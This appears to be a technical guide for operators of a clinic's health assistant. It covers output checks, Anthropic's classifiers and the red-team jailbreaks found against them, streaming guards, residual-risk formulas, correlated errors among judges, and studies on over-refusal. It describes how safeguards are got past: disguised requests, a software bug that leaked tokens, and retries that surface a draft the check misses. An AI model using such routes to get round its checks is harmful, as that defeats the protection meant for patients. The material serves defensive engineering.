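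Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, built a collection of about 29,000 requests with answers and labelled both.

| | Harmless answers | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests | 10,154 | 160 |
| Harmful requests | 6,091 | 12,677 |

A gate that labelled every one of these requests correctly would still have stopped 6,091 harmless answers and let through 160 harmful ones. These are not natural rates, because the team used an uncensored model to produce extra harmful answers. The figure of 160 is probably too low for the clinic, because few innocent questions would lead to weapons advice, but a helpful answer about fever ordinarily includes a dose.

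In *Safe Responses Matter* (July 2026), Li and Zhan examined harmful requests that get harmless answers. They tested guards for models that accept both images and text, and argued that these guards block too much because they don't account for how the model would have replied. Five language models voted on whether each answer was harmful. The table shows the results for the model LLaVA 1.6. OutGuard is Li and Zhan's own guard.

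| Guard | What it judges | Harmful answers let through | Harmless answers blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetector | The request | 6.3% | 70.6% |
| LoD | The request | 0.3% | 62.5% |
| LoD, retrained on labels for answers | The answer | 9.5% | 11.2% |
| ProGuard | The finished answer | 18.7% | 64.8% |
| OutGuard | The answer, from the model's internal state | 5.5% | 7.5% |

Most of the improvement came from changing what the guard learned to predict. When Li and Zhan retrained LoD on labels for answers, its false-block rate fell from 62.5% to 11.2%, but it missed far more harmful answers. Access to the answer was not enough by itself, since ProGuard had the finished text and still blocked most of the harmless answers.

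The scoring also makes the request-based guards look worse than a user would find them. When a guard blocks a harmful request that the model would have refused, the table counts the block as an error, although the user gets a refusal either way. A fairer test uses harmless questions that sound dangerous. On those, OutGuard's over-refusal rate was 58% with LLaVA and 63% with Qwen 3.5, compared with 71% to 100% for its rivals. Li and Zhan also left out harmless requests with harmful answers, which are the clinic's main worry. The clinic couldn't run OutGuard on a hosted model anyway, because OutGuard reads numbers inside the model that the provider doesn't release.

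### Three designs for the check

The simplest design sends the draft answer to the check without the request, so nothing the visitor wrote can sway the verdict. This works when the breach is visible in the draft, as in "give him 5 ml every six hours". It fails when the draft's meaning depends on the question. If a visitor asks whether she can take two more tablets tonight and the draft reads "Yes, that should be fine", the check can't tell that the draft approves a dose, because the dose appears only in the question.

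A check that reads the request and the answer together can catch this. However, an unsafe request can make it flag a harmless answer, much as retrieved documents can change a gate's verdict. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) paired each of 250 safe answers with a safe request and then with an unsafe one, and had guard models classify the answer. The unsafe request raised the share of answers classified as unsafe by 42 percentage points for Qwen3Guard, 31 for WildGuard and 13 for Llama Guard 4.

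ShieldGemma's rate did not change, and NemoGuard's rose by 0.4 points. Both use separate prompt templates for judging requests and judging answers. NemoGuard is the better evidence that separate templates work, because a guard that rarely flags anything would also look stable. Two of the three sizes of ShieldGemma averaged an F1 of about 35 on the team's other tests, while NemoGuard averaged 83. The clinic can apply this idea by instructing its check to judge the answer and use the request only to interpret it. Its gate will also have removed many of the alarming requests before this check runs.

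The remaining design is a cascade, in which a cheap check reads everything and passes doubtful cases to a stronger one:

1. The cheap check scores every draft.
2. The software releases drafts with low scores.
3. The stronger check reads the others and decides.

If the cheap check costs *c*₁ per draft, the stronger one costs *c*₂, and the software escalates a share *e* of drafts, the average cost per draft is *c*₁ + *e* × *c*₂. With a cheap check at a third of the stronger one's price and 10% of drafts escalated, the cascade costs 43% as much as running the stronger check on everything. Because a flag from the cheap check only sends the draft to the stronger one, the cheap check can be oversensitive without annoying anyone. But a harmful draft that the cheap check misses never reaches the stronger one, so the operator should set the cheap check's threshold low. The clinic's cheap check could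 be a pattern that matches any number, in digits or words, near "ml", "mg", "tablet" or "spoonful". The stronger check would then determine whether the sentence gives a dose or just describes what is in the packet.

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has tested all three designs on its own models, as a defence against people seeking help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the original system. Its "constitution" is a written list of permitted content, such as explanations of school chemistry, and forbidden content, such as instructions for purifying restricted chemicals. A language model generates examples from the list, and the team trains two classifiers on them. One checks the request. The other reads only the answer, not the request, and estimates after every token how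 likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the software stops the answer.

In a sample of queries from people paid to break the system, 14% of attempts succeeded when the model had only its own safety training. Adding the request classifier cut this to 2%, and adding the answer classifier as well cut it to 0.5%. The answer classifier therefore stopped about three quarters of the attempts that would have succeeded with the request classifier alone.

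A later version, trained on a constitution about chemical weapons only, reduced the success rate of 10,000 machine-generated attacks from 86% to 4.4%, according to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). It required 23.7% more computation. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, it raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which was not a statistically significant increase.

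The human testing is harder to interpret. In an estimated 3,000-plus hours, nobody found a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that gets detailed answers to all the forbidden test questions. But the testers faced a prototype that refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for a commercial product. When Anthropic opened a demo to the public for a week in February 2025, one of 339 participants found a universal jailbreak.

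In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the separate classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the request. They then built a cascade to reduce computation. In the final version, the first check was a linear probe, a weighted sum of numbers the model already computes while writing. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the software combined the two scores. The table counts serious failures, which are methods that got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model.

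| System | Serious failures found | Computing cost (original design = 100) | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 13 in 695,000 queries | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two exchange classifiers | 5 in 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Cascade starting with a probe | 1 in 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The counts are too small to rank the newer systems. At the original failure rate, testers would have found about four failures in the exchange classifier's 226,000 queries, so finding two is weak evidence of improvement. Together, the three newer systems had eight failures in 993,000 queries, compared with about 19 expected at the original rate, which is reasonable evidence that reading the request with the answer helps. Skilled testers outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the cascade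 of two classifiers, though they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system needs roughly 1% extra computation and refuses 0.05% of queries, "an 87% drop" from the original. That drop is calculated from an earlier figure of 0.38%, which came from a different measurement. In the paper's table, refusals fell by about a third, from 0.073% to 0.050%, and the two intermediate systems refused slightly less often than the final one. The 0.05% is the share of all queries that the system flagged during a month-long trial on real traffic, so it may include some queries that should have been refused.

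An operator that rents a model can't use the probe, for the same reason it can't use OutGuard. It can copy the cascade of two classifiers, which needs only text. The protection figures don't apply to doses, because Anthropic trained these classifiers on weapons information.

### Showing the answer as it is written

If a service streams its answers word by word, a check that waits for the complete answer acts too late, as *NExT-Guard* (2026) points out. The operator can hold back the whole answer, hold back a short buffer, or display each word immediately and cut the answer off if a check fails.

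Holding text back costs time. Suppose the generator writes 50 tokens a second and an answer has 300 tokens in 12 sentences. The time taken by the check varies enormously. In Li and Zhan's tests, OutGuard needed 0.2 seconds per case on average and ProGuard, which reads the finished answer, needed 3.7. With those two speeds, the visitor would wait this long for the first words:

| Method | Fast check (0.2 s) | Slow check (3.7 s) |
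|---|---|---|
| Hold the whole answer | 6.2 s | 9.7 s |
| Hold one sentence | 0.7 s | 4.2 s |
| Display at once, cut off if necessary | No added wait | No added wait |

A sentence buffer works well only if each check takes less time than the generator needs to write the next sentence, which is half a second here. With the slow check, the text would stall after every sentence. If every check took 3.7 seconds and the checks ran one after another, the last sentence would appear after about 45 seconds, far later than if the software had held the whole answer and checked it once.

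*SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard for this kind of buffer. While the generator writes one sentence, the guard checks all the text through the previous sentence, and the software displays that previous sentence only if the text passes. On five test collections, the guard caught 90.5% of unsafe answers within their first two sentences. It wrongly flagged 7.41% of safe answers at some point, and the rate varied from about 4% to 15% between collections.

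Repeated checks add false blocks, as overlapping windows do at the gate, and guards designed for complete answers work poorly on fragments. On the team's own collection, including long passages of reasoning, WildGuard and the whole-answer version of Qwen3Guard each wrongly flagged about 45% of safe answers at some point, and Llama Guard 3 flagged 59%. An operator who adds a buffer therefore can't assume that the existing output check will still work. *FreoStream* (2026) explains that a streaming guard has no access to the words that come next, so it tends to block sensitive passages that turn out to be harmless. For example, a sentence that begins "The usual adult dose is" might end "printed on the packet".

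Stopping an answer midway keeps it fast, but the user may see some harmful text first. Li, Sheng and colleagues trained a monitor that scores each token and stops the answer after a set number of harmful ones. It reached an F1 above 0.95, close to that of checks on complete answers, after seeing 18% of the tokens on average. In a 300-token answer, 18% is 54 tokens, or roughly 40 words, which is enough to include a seven-word dosing instruction such as "Give him five millilitres every four hours". Requiring more harmful tokens before stopping reduces false alarms but lets the user read more. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) uses a similar rule in its tests, counting an answer as unsafe after two unsafe predictions in a row.

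*ADTGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) checks each token before releasing it, so the user never sees the flagged token. The software still can't take back earlier words whose meaning becomes clear only later. It also has to stop the answer promptly once the classifier flags it. During the human tests of Anthropic's 2025 prototype, one participant seemed to have found a universal jailbreak, but the classifier had flagged the answer and a bug in the surrounding software had let up to 128 more tokens through.

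Cutting an answer off partway can itself do harm in a medical service. If an answer begins by explaining that most fevers pass at home and the software stops it before the list of symptoms that need an ambulance, the parent reads only the reassurance. The clinic's answers are short, so it should hold each one until the check has finished and show a "writing" indicator meanwhile. A buffer makes more sense for a service that writes several pages at a time.

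### After a failed check

When a draft fails the check, a prewritten answer on the same topic serves the visitor better than a plain refusal, though a refusal is the easiest response. Someone who asks what helps with a fever, which is an acceptable question, and reads "I can't help with that" will be puzzled, because she can't know that the draft contained a dose she hadn't asked for. The clinic could keep a prewritten answer for fever, with general advice, the warning signs and the pharmacy's number.

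The software can also ask the generator for another draft. This is sensible once, because many failures are accidents that a new draft won't repeat. Repeating it until a draft passes is dangerous. Let *v* be the share of drafts for a given request that break the policy, *m* the share of those that the check misses, and *b* the share of good drafts that it wrongly blocks. The chance that the check blocks a draft is:

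*q* = 1 − (1 − *v*)(1 − *b*) − *v* × *m*

If the software allows up to *n* independent drafts, the chance that the visitor receives a bad one is:

*P*ₙ = *v* × *m* × (1 − *q*ⁿ) / (1 − *q*)

Suppose the check misses 10% of bad drafts and wrongly blocks 5% of good ones. Suppose also that 5% of drafts are bad for an easy request, and 90% for a hard one, such as a disguised dosing question that the gate has approved.

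| Drafts allowed | Bad answer reaches the visitor, easy request | Bad answer reaches the visitor, hard request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50% | 9% |
| 2 | 0.55% | 16% |
| 5 | 0.55% | 31% |
| No limit | 0.55% | 49% |

The check stops most bad answers to the hard request if the software generates only one draft. But if the software can retry without limit, it will discard the bad drafts that the check recognises until it produces either a good draft or a bad one that the check misses, and the user is almost as likely to see a bad answer as a good one. For example, if the clinic's check catches "5 ml" but not "a small spoonful", the software will discard every draft that says "5 ml" and display the one that says "a small spoonful".

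If the software restates the rule ("give no dose in any form") when it asks for a new draft, *v* should fall. If it reports only which words triggered the check, the generator may replace those words and keep the dose. The clinic should allow one new draft with the rule restated, check it, and use the prewritten answer if that draft fails.

A member of staff can also review the failed draft, as doctors review g-AMIE's cases. This suits a service whose users can wait. A parent with a feverish child at two in the morning can't wait, so the clinic should show the prewritten answer immediately and leave the review for the next day.

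### Checks at several stages

Some services carry out many steps before they write anything for the user. A deep research system plans an investigation, searches the web and then writes a report, so a bad source found early can shape everything after it. Huang, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety*, built DeepResearchGuard, which puts a check at each of four stages:

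1. The input guard assigns the user's question a category and a severity from 1 to 3. At 3 the system stops, and at 1 or 2 a language model rewrites the question.
2. The plan guard does the same with the research plan, and can ask for a new plan instead of stopping.
3. The research guard looks for malicious web addresses and content. It also rates each source from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, authority and timeliness.
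4. The output guard blocks a report of severity 3 and removes the unsafe passages from a milder one. It then scores the report on five qualities, including credibility and depth.

The guards share information. Each looks up similar past cases before deciding, and a problem found at one stage makes the next stage stricter. Each guard outputs a confidence score. If the score falls below a threshold, the system sends the verdict to a person to confirm or change. The threshold is normally 0.5, but 0.7 or 0.8 in the stricter modes.

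The team tested the system with five models on 828 requests and reports that it improved the rate of successful defence by 16.53% and cut over-refusal to 6%. These results may somewhat overstate the system's performance, because the model that normally acts as the guard, OpenAI's o4-mini, also wrote some of the test requests. Using one model at all four stages may also lead the guards to make the same errors.

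An operator copying the design would need to change two details. First, when confidence is low, the user can be the one who confirms the verdict, and may mark the content as safe. That is reasonable for a researcher checking her own project, but it would let a visitor to the clinic's website approve his own forbidden request. Second, the research guard gives a malicious source the lowest score and a warning label, then passes it to the report writer along with the others. As with SHIELD's "block" action, this relies on the model following an instruction, so code should remove the source instead.

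## Harmful answers to approved requests, and how to estimate them

The gate, the system prompt and the output check all fail sometimes. The harm that still reaches users after every check has run is the residual risk. An approved request can end in a harmful answer in five ways:

1. The request breaks the policy and the gate misses it, for example because a visitor has disguised a dosing question as homework.
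2. The request is legitimate, but the answer is wrong or dangerous. A parent asks when a fever is urgent, and the answer doesn't mention a stiff neck.
3. The answer would suit most people but is dangerous for this one. The assistant recommends plenty of fluids to a visitor who has to limit them because of heart failure.
4. The model usually answers the question well but, because it picks its words partly at random, occasionally produces a bad answer.
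5. Several requests that are harmless singly add up to something harmful.

A more accurate gate would catch the disguised dosing question. It would still approve the questions about fever, and rightly so.

### Dual-use requests

Dual-use requests are ones that an honest person and a dangerous one could send in the same words, like the question about the highest safe dose of a painkiller. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* that a model can't handle these requests safely by judging the user's intent. Their example is two differently worded requests for the same information about the electrical circuit for setting off a pyrotechnic material. OpenAI's o3 model, which was trained either to comply or to refuse, fully answered the version that read like an engineering calculation but refused the one that began by asking how to light the material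 at a distance.

OpenAI's alternative, safe-completion training, judges the answer. During training, one model scores each answer for safety and another scores it for helpfulness, both from 0 to 1, and the reward is the product:

reward = helpfulness × safety

Training gives no reward for a seriously unsafe answer, however helpful, and little for a bare refusal, so the model does best by giving as much help as the policy permits. Offering a safe alternative or explaining a refusal counts as help. On the pyrotechnics question, GPT-5, which was trained this way, withheld the numbers and pointed to safety standards and the manufacturer's data.

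The team tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic, with four answers to each. In a controlled comparison of two models that differed only in their safety training, the safe-completion model was safer on dual-use prompts and about equally safe on harmless and malicious ones. GPT-5 Thinking beat o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones, but they differ in many other ways, so the controlled comparison is better evidence for the method.

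People also rated answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, without seeing OpenAI's policy. In the controlled comparison, they judged 10% of the safe-completion model's answers unsafe, against 13% for the other model. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of pairs and the other model's in 30%. The method therefore improved helpfulness much more than safety.

The remaining failures were milder. On 620 biology prompts, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. In the controlled comparison, however, the safe-completion model gave slightly more unsafe answers to malicious requests for help with illicit acts, though the team thinks these extra failures were probably minor. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a wider move in research from bare refusals towards safe and informative answers, although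 its own method keeps the refusal and adds an explanation.

A gate also judges only the request, so it is in much the same position as o3. Safe-completion training can make the model's answer less harmful when the gate wrongly approves a request, but it can't improve the gate's verdict. The training also follows the provider's policy, which probably doesn't include the clinic's rule on doses.

The clinic's flat ban on doses avoids the problem of intent, but it doesn't cover questions such as which household medicines are dangerous together. The clinic could let the generator explain safe storage and give the poisons helpline number, but instruct it not to list dangerous combinations.

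### Legitimate questions with dangerous answers

In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) measured how often models give medical advice that could do serious harm. They started from 100 written consultations in which a primary care doctor had asked a specialist for advice, and changed details to protect the patients. They listed 4,249 actions a doctor might take in these cases, such as ordering a test or prescribing a drug. Three physicians rated every action for its benefit and possible harm. A model could fail by recommending a harmful action or by leaving out a necessary one. The team counted an error as severe only if all three physicians had rated it severe.

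The main results cover 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources, tested up to mid-2026. Following the advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. The clinical tools had the lowest rates.

In one case, a woman with advanced skin cancer had reacted severely to an infusion and wanted to continue treatment. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergist, while Gemini 2.5 Pro suggested going ahead with precautions. Gemini's error was in what it recommended, but more than 80% of the severe errors were omissions.

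An output check that looks only for forbidden content will miss omissions. If the clinic's assistant explains how to make a feverish child comfortable but leaves out the danger signs, the answer passes because it contains no diagnosis or dose. The clinic can have its check look for required content as well. It could also use the more reliable method of having its software add a prewritten list of danger signs to every answer about fever.

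Wu and colleagues warn that their figures describe a selected set of cases and aren't real-world rates of harm. The cases were puzzling enough for a doctor to consult a specialist, so they are much harder than most questions on a clinic's website. The automatic grader was also strict and often counted an action as missing when the answer only implied it. Two findings probably still apply to easier questions. Every model did worse when the team changed details that shouldn't have affected the advice, and the general-purpose models did better when a prompt asked for complete recommendations.

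The study also included an imaginary adviser that always did nothing. This could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, more than any model. A false block can therefore also cause harm, because the visitor still has a medical problem, though the clinic's fixed text does send people to a pharmacist or the phone line.

Evidence on patients' own questions is less rigorous. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites a physician-led evaluation that found 5% to 13% of chatbot answers to real patients' questions unsafe. In *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) analysed a much larger set of 15,555 real conversations about health. They collected these by paying 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to donate their ChatGPT histories. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the safety of the answers from 1 to 7, and the researchers classed scores of 3 or below as high-risk.

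Between 20.6% and 26.3% of conversations were high-risk, depending on the country. The type of question made a large difference:

| Type of conversation | High-risk share, lowest to highest country |
|---|---|
| General health information | 7.9%–11.9% |
| Emotional wellbeing | 22.7%–34.3% |
| Symptoms and health concerns | 33.4%–40.3% |
| Managing a condition | 39.8%–47.7% |

One of the researchers read 128 of the high-risk conversations. In 61, ChatGPT had given incorrect or harmful advice, and in 56 it had failed to refer the person to a professional or to urgent care. (Some conversations had both faults.)

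The overall rate of about one in five is per conversation, not per answer. Each conversation took the score of its worst answer, so long conversations had more chances to count as high-risk. No doctors checked the scores, and the researchers had no information about what happened to the users. The reader of the 128 conversations found a fault in every one, but knew that the judge had already flagged them.

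There are other reasons to be cautious about the absolute rate. *No-Harm-Jury* cites a study in which language models scoring the same answers showed almost no agreement on absolute scores (0.042, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Wu and colleagues' grader, by contrast, agreed with physicians about as well as the physicians agreed with each other, probably because it compared each answer with a detailed list of actions. The differences between types of question in Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's study are therefore more believable than the one-in-five figure. They suggest that the clinic's policy of permitting general information and excluding individual diagnosis is sensible.

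The rate rose steadily from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1 in all four countries, and the newest model, GPT-5.2, reversed the rise in only two. The increase remained after the researchers adjusted for country and type of question, but they couldn't fully separate the effect of the model from that of the period in which people used it. Even so, an operator shouldn't assume that an upgrade makes health answers safer.

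### Answers to people in distress

A visitor in crisis might not ask for anything the policy forbids. For example, a gate with only the clinic's two rules would approve "I can't cope any more" because the visitor isn't asking for a diagnosis or a dose.

Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues (2025), in *Between Help and Harm*, tested how five models respond to such messages. Their 2,046 test messages, selected from about 239,000 in public mental health datasets, covered suicidal thoughts, self-harm, panic, violent thoughts, drug problems and risky behaviour. Each model answered every message three times. Another model then scored the answers from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate), following a protocol written by experts.

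GPT-5-nano and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp rarely gave harmful answers, while GPT-4o-mini, Llama 4 Scout and Grok 4 Fast did so much more often. Self-harm and suicidal thoughts were among the worst categories. GPT-5-nano is a small model, so size doesn't explain the ranking, and the team gives more credit to safety training. All five models handled indirect signs of danger poorly and relied heavily on formulaic replies. These shared weaknesses matter more to an operator than the ranking, which is of limited use because providers have since released newer models.

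Earlier research found similar results. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, a review, describes a test in which three chatbots were each asked 30 questions 100 times. ChatGPT and Claude always answered the questions experts had rated very low risk, and all three chatbots declined the very high-risk ones. In the four studies that compared chatbots with clinical standards, the chatbots failed mostly at intermediate risk. A gate will probably have the same difficulty, because intermediate-risk messages seldom contain the explicit words that a crisis pattern matches.

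Excessive caution also fails people in distress. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, another review, reports a study of 29 chatbots in which most offered emergency contacts but often gave inaccurate details. In another study it covers, only 4% of answers to suicide-related questions contained evidence-based advice on prevention. The clinic shouldn't rely on the generator for a crisis number. Its staff can put a checked number in a fixed text, and the software can add that text whenever a message might indicate distress.

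### Facts about the user that the gate never sees

Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, tested how much the safety of an answer depends on who receives it. They asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro plain questions about health and money. Professionals in those fields wrote profiles of imaginary clients with low, medium or high vulnerability, taking account of illness, debt and isolation. A judge model scored each answer from 1 to 7, first without a profile and then with one.

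For highly vulnerable people, giving the judge the person's profile lowered the average safety score from 5 ("safe") to 3 ("somewhat unsafe"). For people with medium vulnerability, scores for health answers fell by about one point. The judge was apparently responding to what the profiles contained, not marking down every answer that came with one, because the profiles of people with low vulnerability left scores about the same or raised them. However, no expert checked the judge's scores.

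The team then tested whether users could solve the problem by saying more about themselves. Adding up to five facts to the question raised the score for highly vulnerable people from 3 to almost 4, but the scores with and without the profile still differed by about one point. The choice of facts made no significant difference. For health questions, the five facts users said they were most likely to mention were nearly the same as the five professionals considered most relevant.

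Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found a similar effect in 5,657 real conversations for which they could build a profile from what the user had told ChatGPT earlier. When the judge had this profile, the high-risk share rose by 13 to 17 percentage points. About a quarter of the conversations that had looked low-risk became high-risk, while only 6% to 10% of the high-risk ones became low-risk. The high-risk share rose most for fitness advice, by 26 to 30 points, because an exercise or diet plan that suits most people can hurt someone with an ulcer or an eating disorder. This study borrowed its scoring rules from the earlier one, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems.

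ChatGPT could in principle have used its users' earlier conversations, but the clinic's visitors are anonymous. The gate, the generator and the output check therefore all lack the visitor's medical history, and so would any additional check. The clinic can have the assistant ask about long-term illnesses and regular medicines before it gives advice. It can also include exceptions in the answer, such as "unless a doctor has told you to limit fluids". Exceptions are the better default because they don't require the clinic to send extra personal information to the provider.

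### A formula for the expected number

An operator can combine the error rates of the gate, the generator and the output check into one estimate:

expected harmful answers = *N*[*p*(1 − *r*)*h*₁*m*₁ + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)*h*₀*m*₀]

The first product inside the brackets covers forbidden requests and the second covers legitimate ones. The terms are:

- *N*, the number of requests
- *p*, the share of requests that break the policy
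- *r*, the share of forbidden requests that the gate stops
- *f*, the share of legitimate requests that the gate wrongly blocks
- *h*₁ and *h*₀, the chance that the generator writes a harmful answer to an approved request that is forbidden (*h*₁) or legitimate (*h*₀)
- *m*₁ and *m*₀, the share of those harmful answers that the output check misses, again for forbidden (*m*₁) and legitimate (*m*₀) requests

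As an invented example, suppose a service receives a million requests, 1% of which break the policy. The gate stops 95% of the forbidden requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the legitimate ones. Of the requests that get through, the generator gives harmful answers to 20% of the forbidden ones and 0.1% of the legitimate ones. The output check misses 20% of the harmful answers to forbidden requests and 50% of those to legitimate requests.

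| | Forbidden requests | Legitimate requests |
|---|---|---|
| Requests received | 10,000 | 990,000 |
| Requests the gate approves | 500 | 980,100 |
| Harmful answers the generator writes | 100 | 980 |
| Harmful answers that reach users | 20 | 490 |

About 510 harmful answers reach users, and 96% of them follow legitimate requests. A forbidden request that gets through is 200 times as likely to produce a harmful answer as an approved legitimate one, but there are almost 2,000 times as many approved legitimate requests. The next table shows the results of changing one figure at a time.

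| Change | Harmful answers that reach users |
|---|---|
| No change | 510 |
| Gate stops 99% of forbidden requests, not 95% | 494 |
| Gate blocks 5% of legitimate requests, not 1% | 490 |
| Generator errs on 0.05% of legitimate requests, not 0.1% | 265 |
| Output check misses 20% of harmful answers to legitimate requests, not 50% | 216 |
| No gate | 895 |

Raising *r* from 95% to 99% would be a considerable technical achievement, but it would prevent only 16 harmful answers. Blocking more legitimate requests would prevent about 20 and add 39,600 refusals, or roughly 2,000 for each harmful answer avoided. The gate is still worth having, since without it there would be 895 harmful answers. However, it already removes most of the harm that a gate can remove, so the operator would do more good by working on the generator's answers.

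That conclusion depends on the invented figures. If 20% of requests broke the policy, as might happen during an organised attack, forbidden and legitimate requests would each produce about 400 harmful answers. The formula also counts all harmful answers equally. If a harmful answer to a forbidden request did 25 times as much damage on average as one to a legitimate request, the 20 harmful answers to forbidden requests would do about as much damage as the 490 to legitimate ones. Such a difference is unlikely for the clinic but plausible for a service that answers questions about chemistry.

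The result is most sensitive to *h*₀, which depends largely on how "harmful" is defined. If the operator set *h*₀ to 5%, the bottom of the range that *No-Harm-Jury* cites for unsafe answers, legitimate requests alone would produce about 24,500 harmful answers that reach users. One evaluator may call an answer unsafe because it lacks a referral, while another may count only advice that would injure someone who followed it. The operator has to choose one definition and apply it to all four *h* and *m* terms. The result is not a count of injuries under either definition, because many people ignore the advice or check it elsewhere.

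A value of 50% for *m*₀ may also be too optimistic. Suppose that 80% of the harmful answers to legitimate requests are omissions, and that the output check looks only for forbidden content. It would miss all of the omissions, and if it also missed 20% of the other harmful answers, *m*₀ would be 84%. The number of harmful answers from legitimate requests would rise from 490 to 823.

### Why the rates are not independent

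The formula is exact only if the operator measures each rate on the cases that reach that stage. This means measuring *h*₁ on forbidden requests that the gate has approved, and *m*₁ on the harmful answers to those requests. Operators often have separate test results for each component instead. Multiplying those results assumes that the components fail independently, but a request that makes the gate fail is likely to make the generator and the output check fail too.

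In another invented example, 1,000 of 10,000 forbidden requests are cleverly disguised and the other 9,000 are plain. To measure how well the output check works, the operator gives it one harmful answer to each request.

| | Disguised requests | Plain requests | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate misses the request | 41% | 1% | 5% |
| Generator writes a harmful answer | 65% | 15% | 20% |
| Output check misses a harmful answer | 65% | 15% | 20% |

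Multiplying the averages again gives 20 harmful answers. Calculating the two groups separately gives 173 from the disguised requests and 2 from the plain ones. The true total is therefore 175, almost nine times the estimate, even though every average is unchanged. If the failures overlapped completely, the total would be 500.

Research on language models gives good reason to expect overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. On another collection, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more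 often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

These figures somewhat exaggerate the problem, because some wrong options would tempt anyone. They also measure how often two models make the same mistake when both are wrong, whereas an operator mainly needs to know how often both are wrong about the same request. Kim and colleagues also ran a test closer to an output check, in which one model marked another's answers and accepted wrong answers that matched its own. Likewise, the clinic's output check will accept the generator's mistake about a medicine if it would make the same mistake itself.

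Later studies found similar overlap in other tasks, although they disagree about how much it helps to mix companies:

- *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean that the errors rose and fell exactly together. The paper cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters.
- *Hidden Clones* (2026) tested 17 models that read images and text. The correlation was 0.67 within a family of models and 0.53 between families. By the paper's calculation, a vote among all 17 had the statistical power of fewer than three independent voters.
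- *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that models acting as judges had about equally correlated errors whether they came from the same provider or from different ones.
- *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another kind of model that grades text. The language models repeated nearly all of one grader's confident errors, and passing cases from one kind of judge to the other brought only small gains.

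For two checks with the same miss rate *m*, the effect is easy to calculate. If *ρ* is the correlation between their misses, the chance that both miss a harmful answer is:

*m*² + *ρ* × *m* × (1 − *m*)

If each check misses 20% and they fail independently, together they miss 4%. If their failures have a correlation of 0.5, together they miss 12%, and the second check catches only 40% of what the first misses, instead of 80%.

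Wu and colleagues' medical tests suggest that using a different company's model is worthwhile, but the gain is modest. Review by a different model scored 2.6 percentage points higher on average than self-review, and the strength of the final reviewer mattered more. They also tested 101 doctors, who made different errors from the AI assistant they were using. Adding all the assistant's recommendations to the doctors' own plans would have outperformed both the doctors and the assistant.

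The clinic should therefore choose its output check mainly for accuracy, and prefer another company's model if two are equally accurate. It should also include a check that works differently, such as the pattern that matches numbers near "ml" or "tablet". The pattern has obvious gaps, but its errors don't come from misinterpreting a sentence, as a language model's can.

Overlap can also reduce the total. The gate probably blocks more legitimate questions about symptoms than about vaccination dates. If symptom questions are also the ones the generator most often answers badly, blocking them lowers the average *h*₀ of the remaining requests. But the people who asked them get no answer, and they may be the ones who most needed one.

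### Rare answers and large numbers

Testing can easily miss a harmful answer that appears once in 100,000 replies. An operator that tests 1,000 replies has about a 1% chance of seeing it. In a million replies, it would appear about ten times. The clinic, with 1,000 messages a day, would give three or four such answers a year.

In practice, some questions are much more likely to produce a harmful answer than others. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, assign each query *i* its own probability *q*ᵢ of producing a given behaviour. If each of *n* queries receives one answer, the chance of at least one occurrence is:

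1 − (1 − *q*₁)(1 − *q*₂) … (1 − *q*ₙ)

This chance can become high even if no single query is likely to cause trouble. The most dangerous of a million queries will also usually have a higher *q* than the most dangerous of a thousand, so an operator can't assume that the worst query in its test is the worst it will meet.

Jones and colleagues found that this growth follows a regular pattern, which they use for forecasting. They estimate *q* for every query in a small test, take the ten highest values and transform them as −log(−log *q*). The transformed values lie close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of queries, and extending the line gives a forecast for larger numbers. An invented case shows what such a line implies:

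| Number of queries | Highest *q* expected |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
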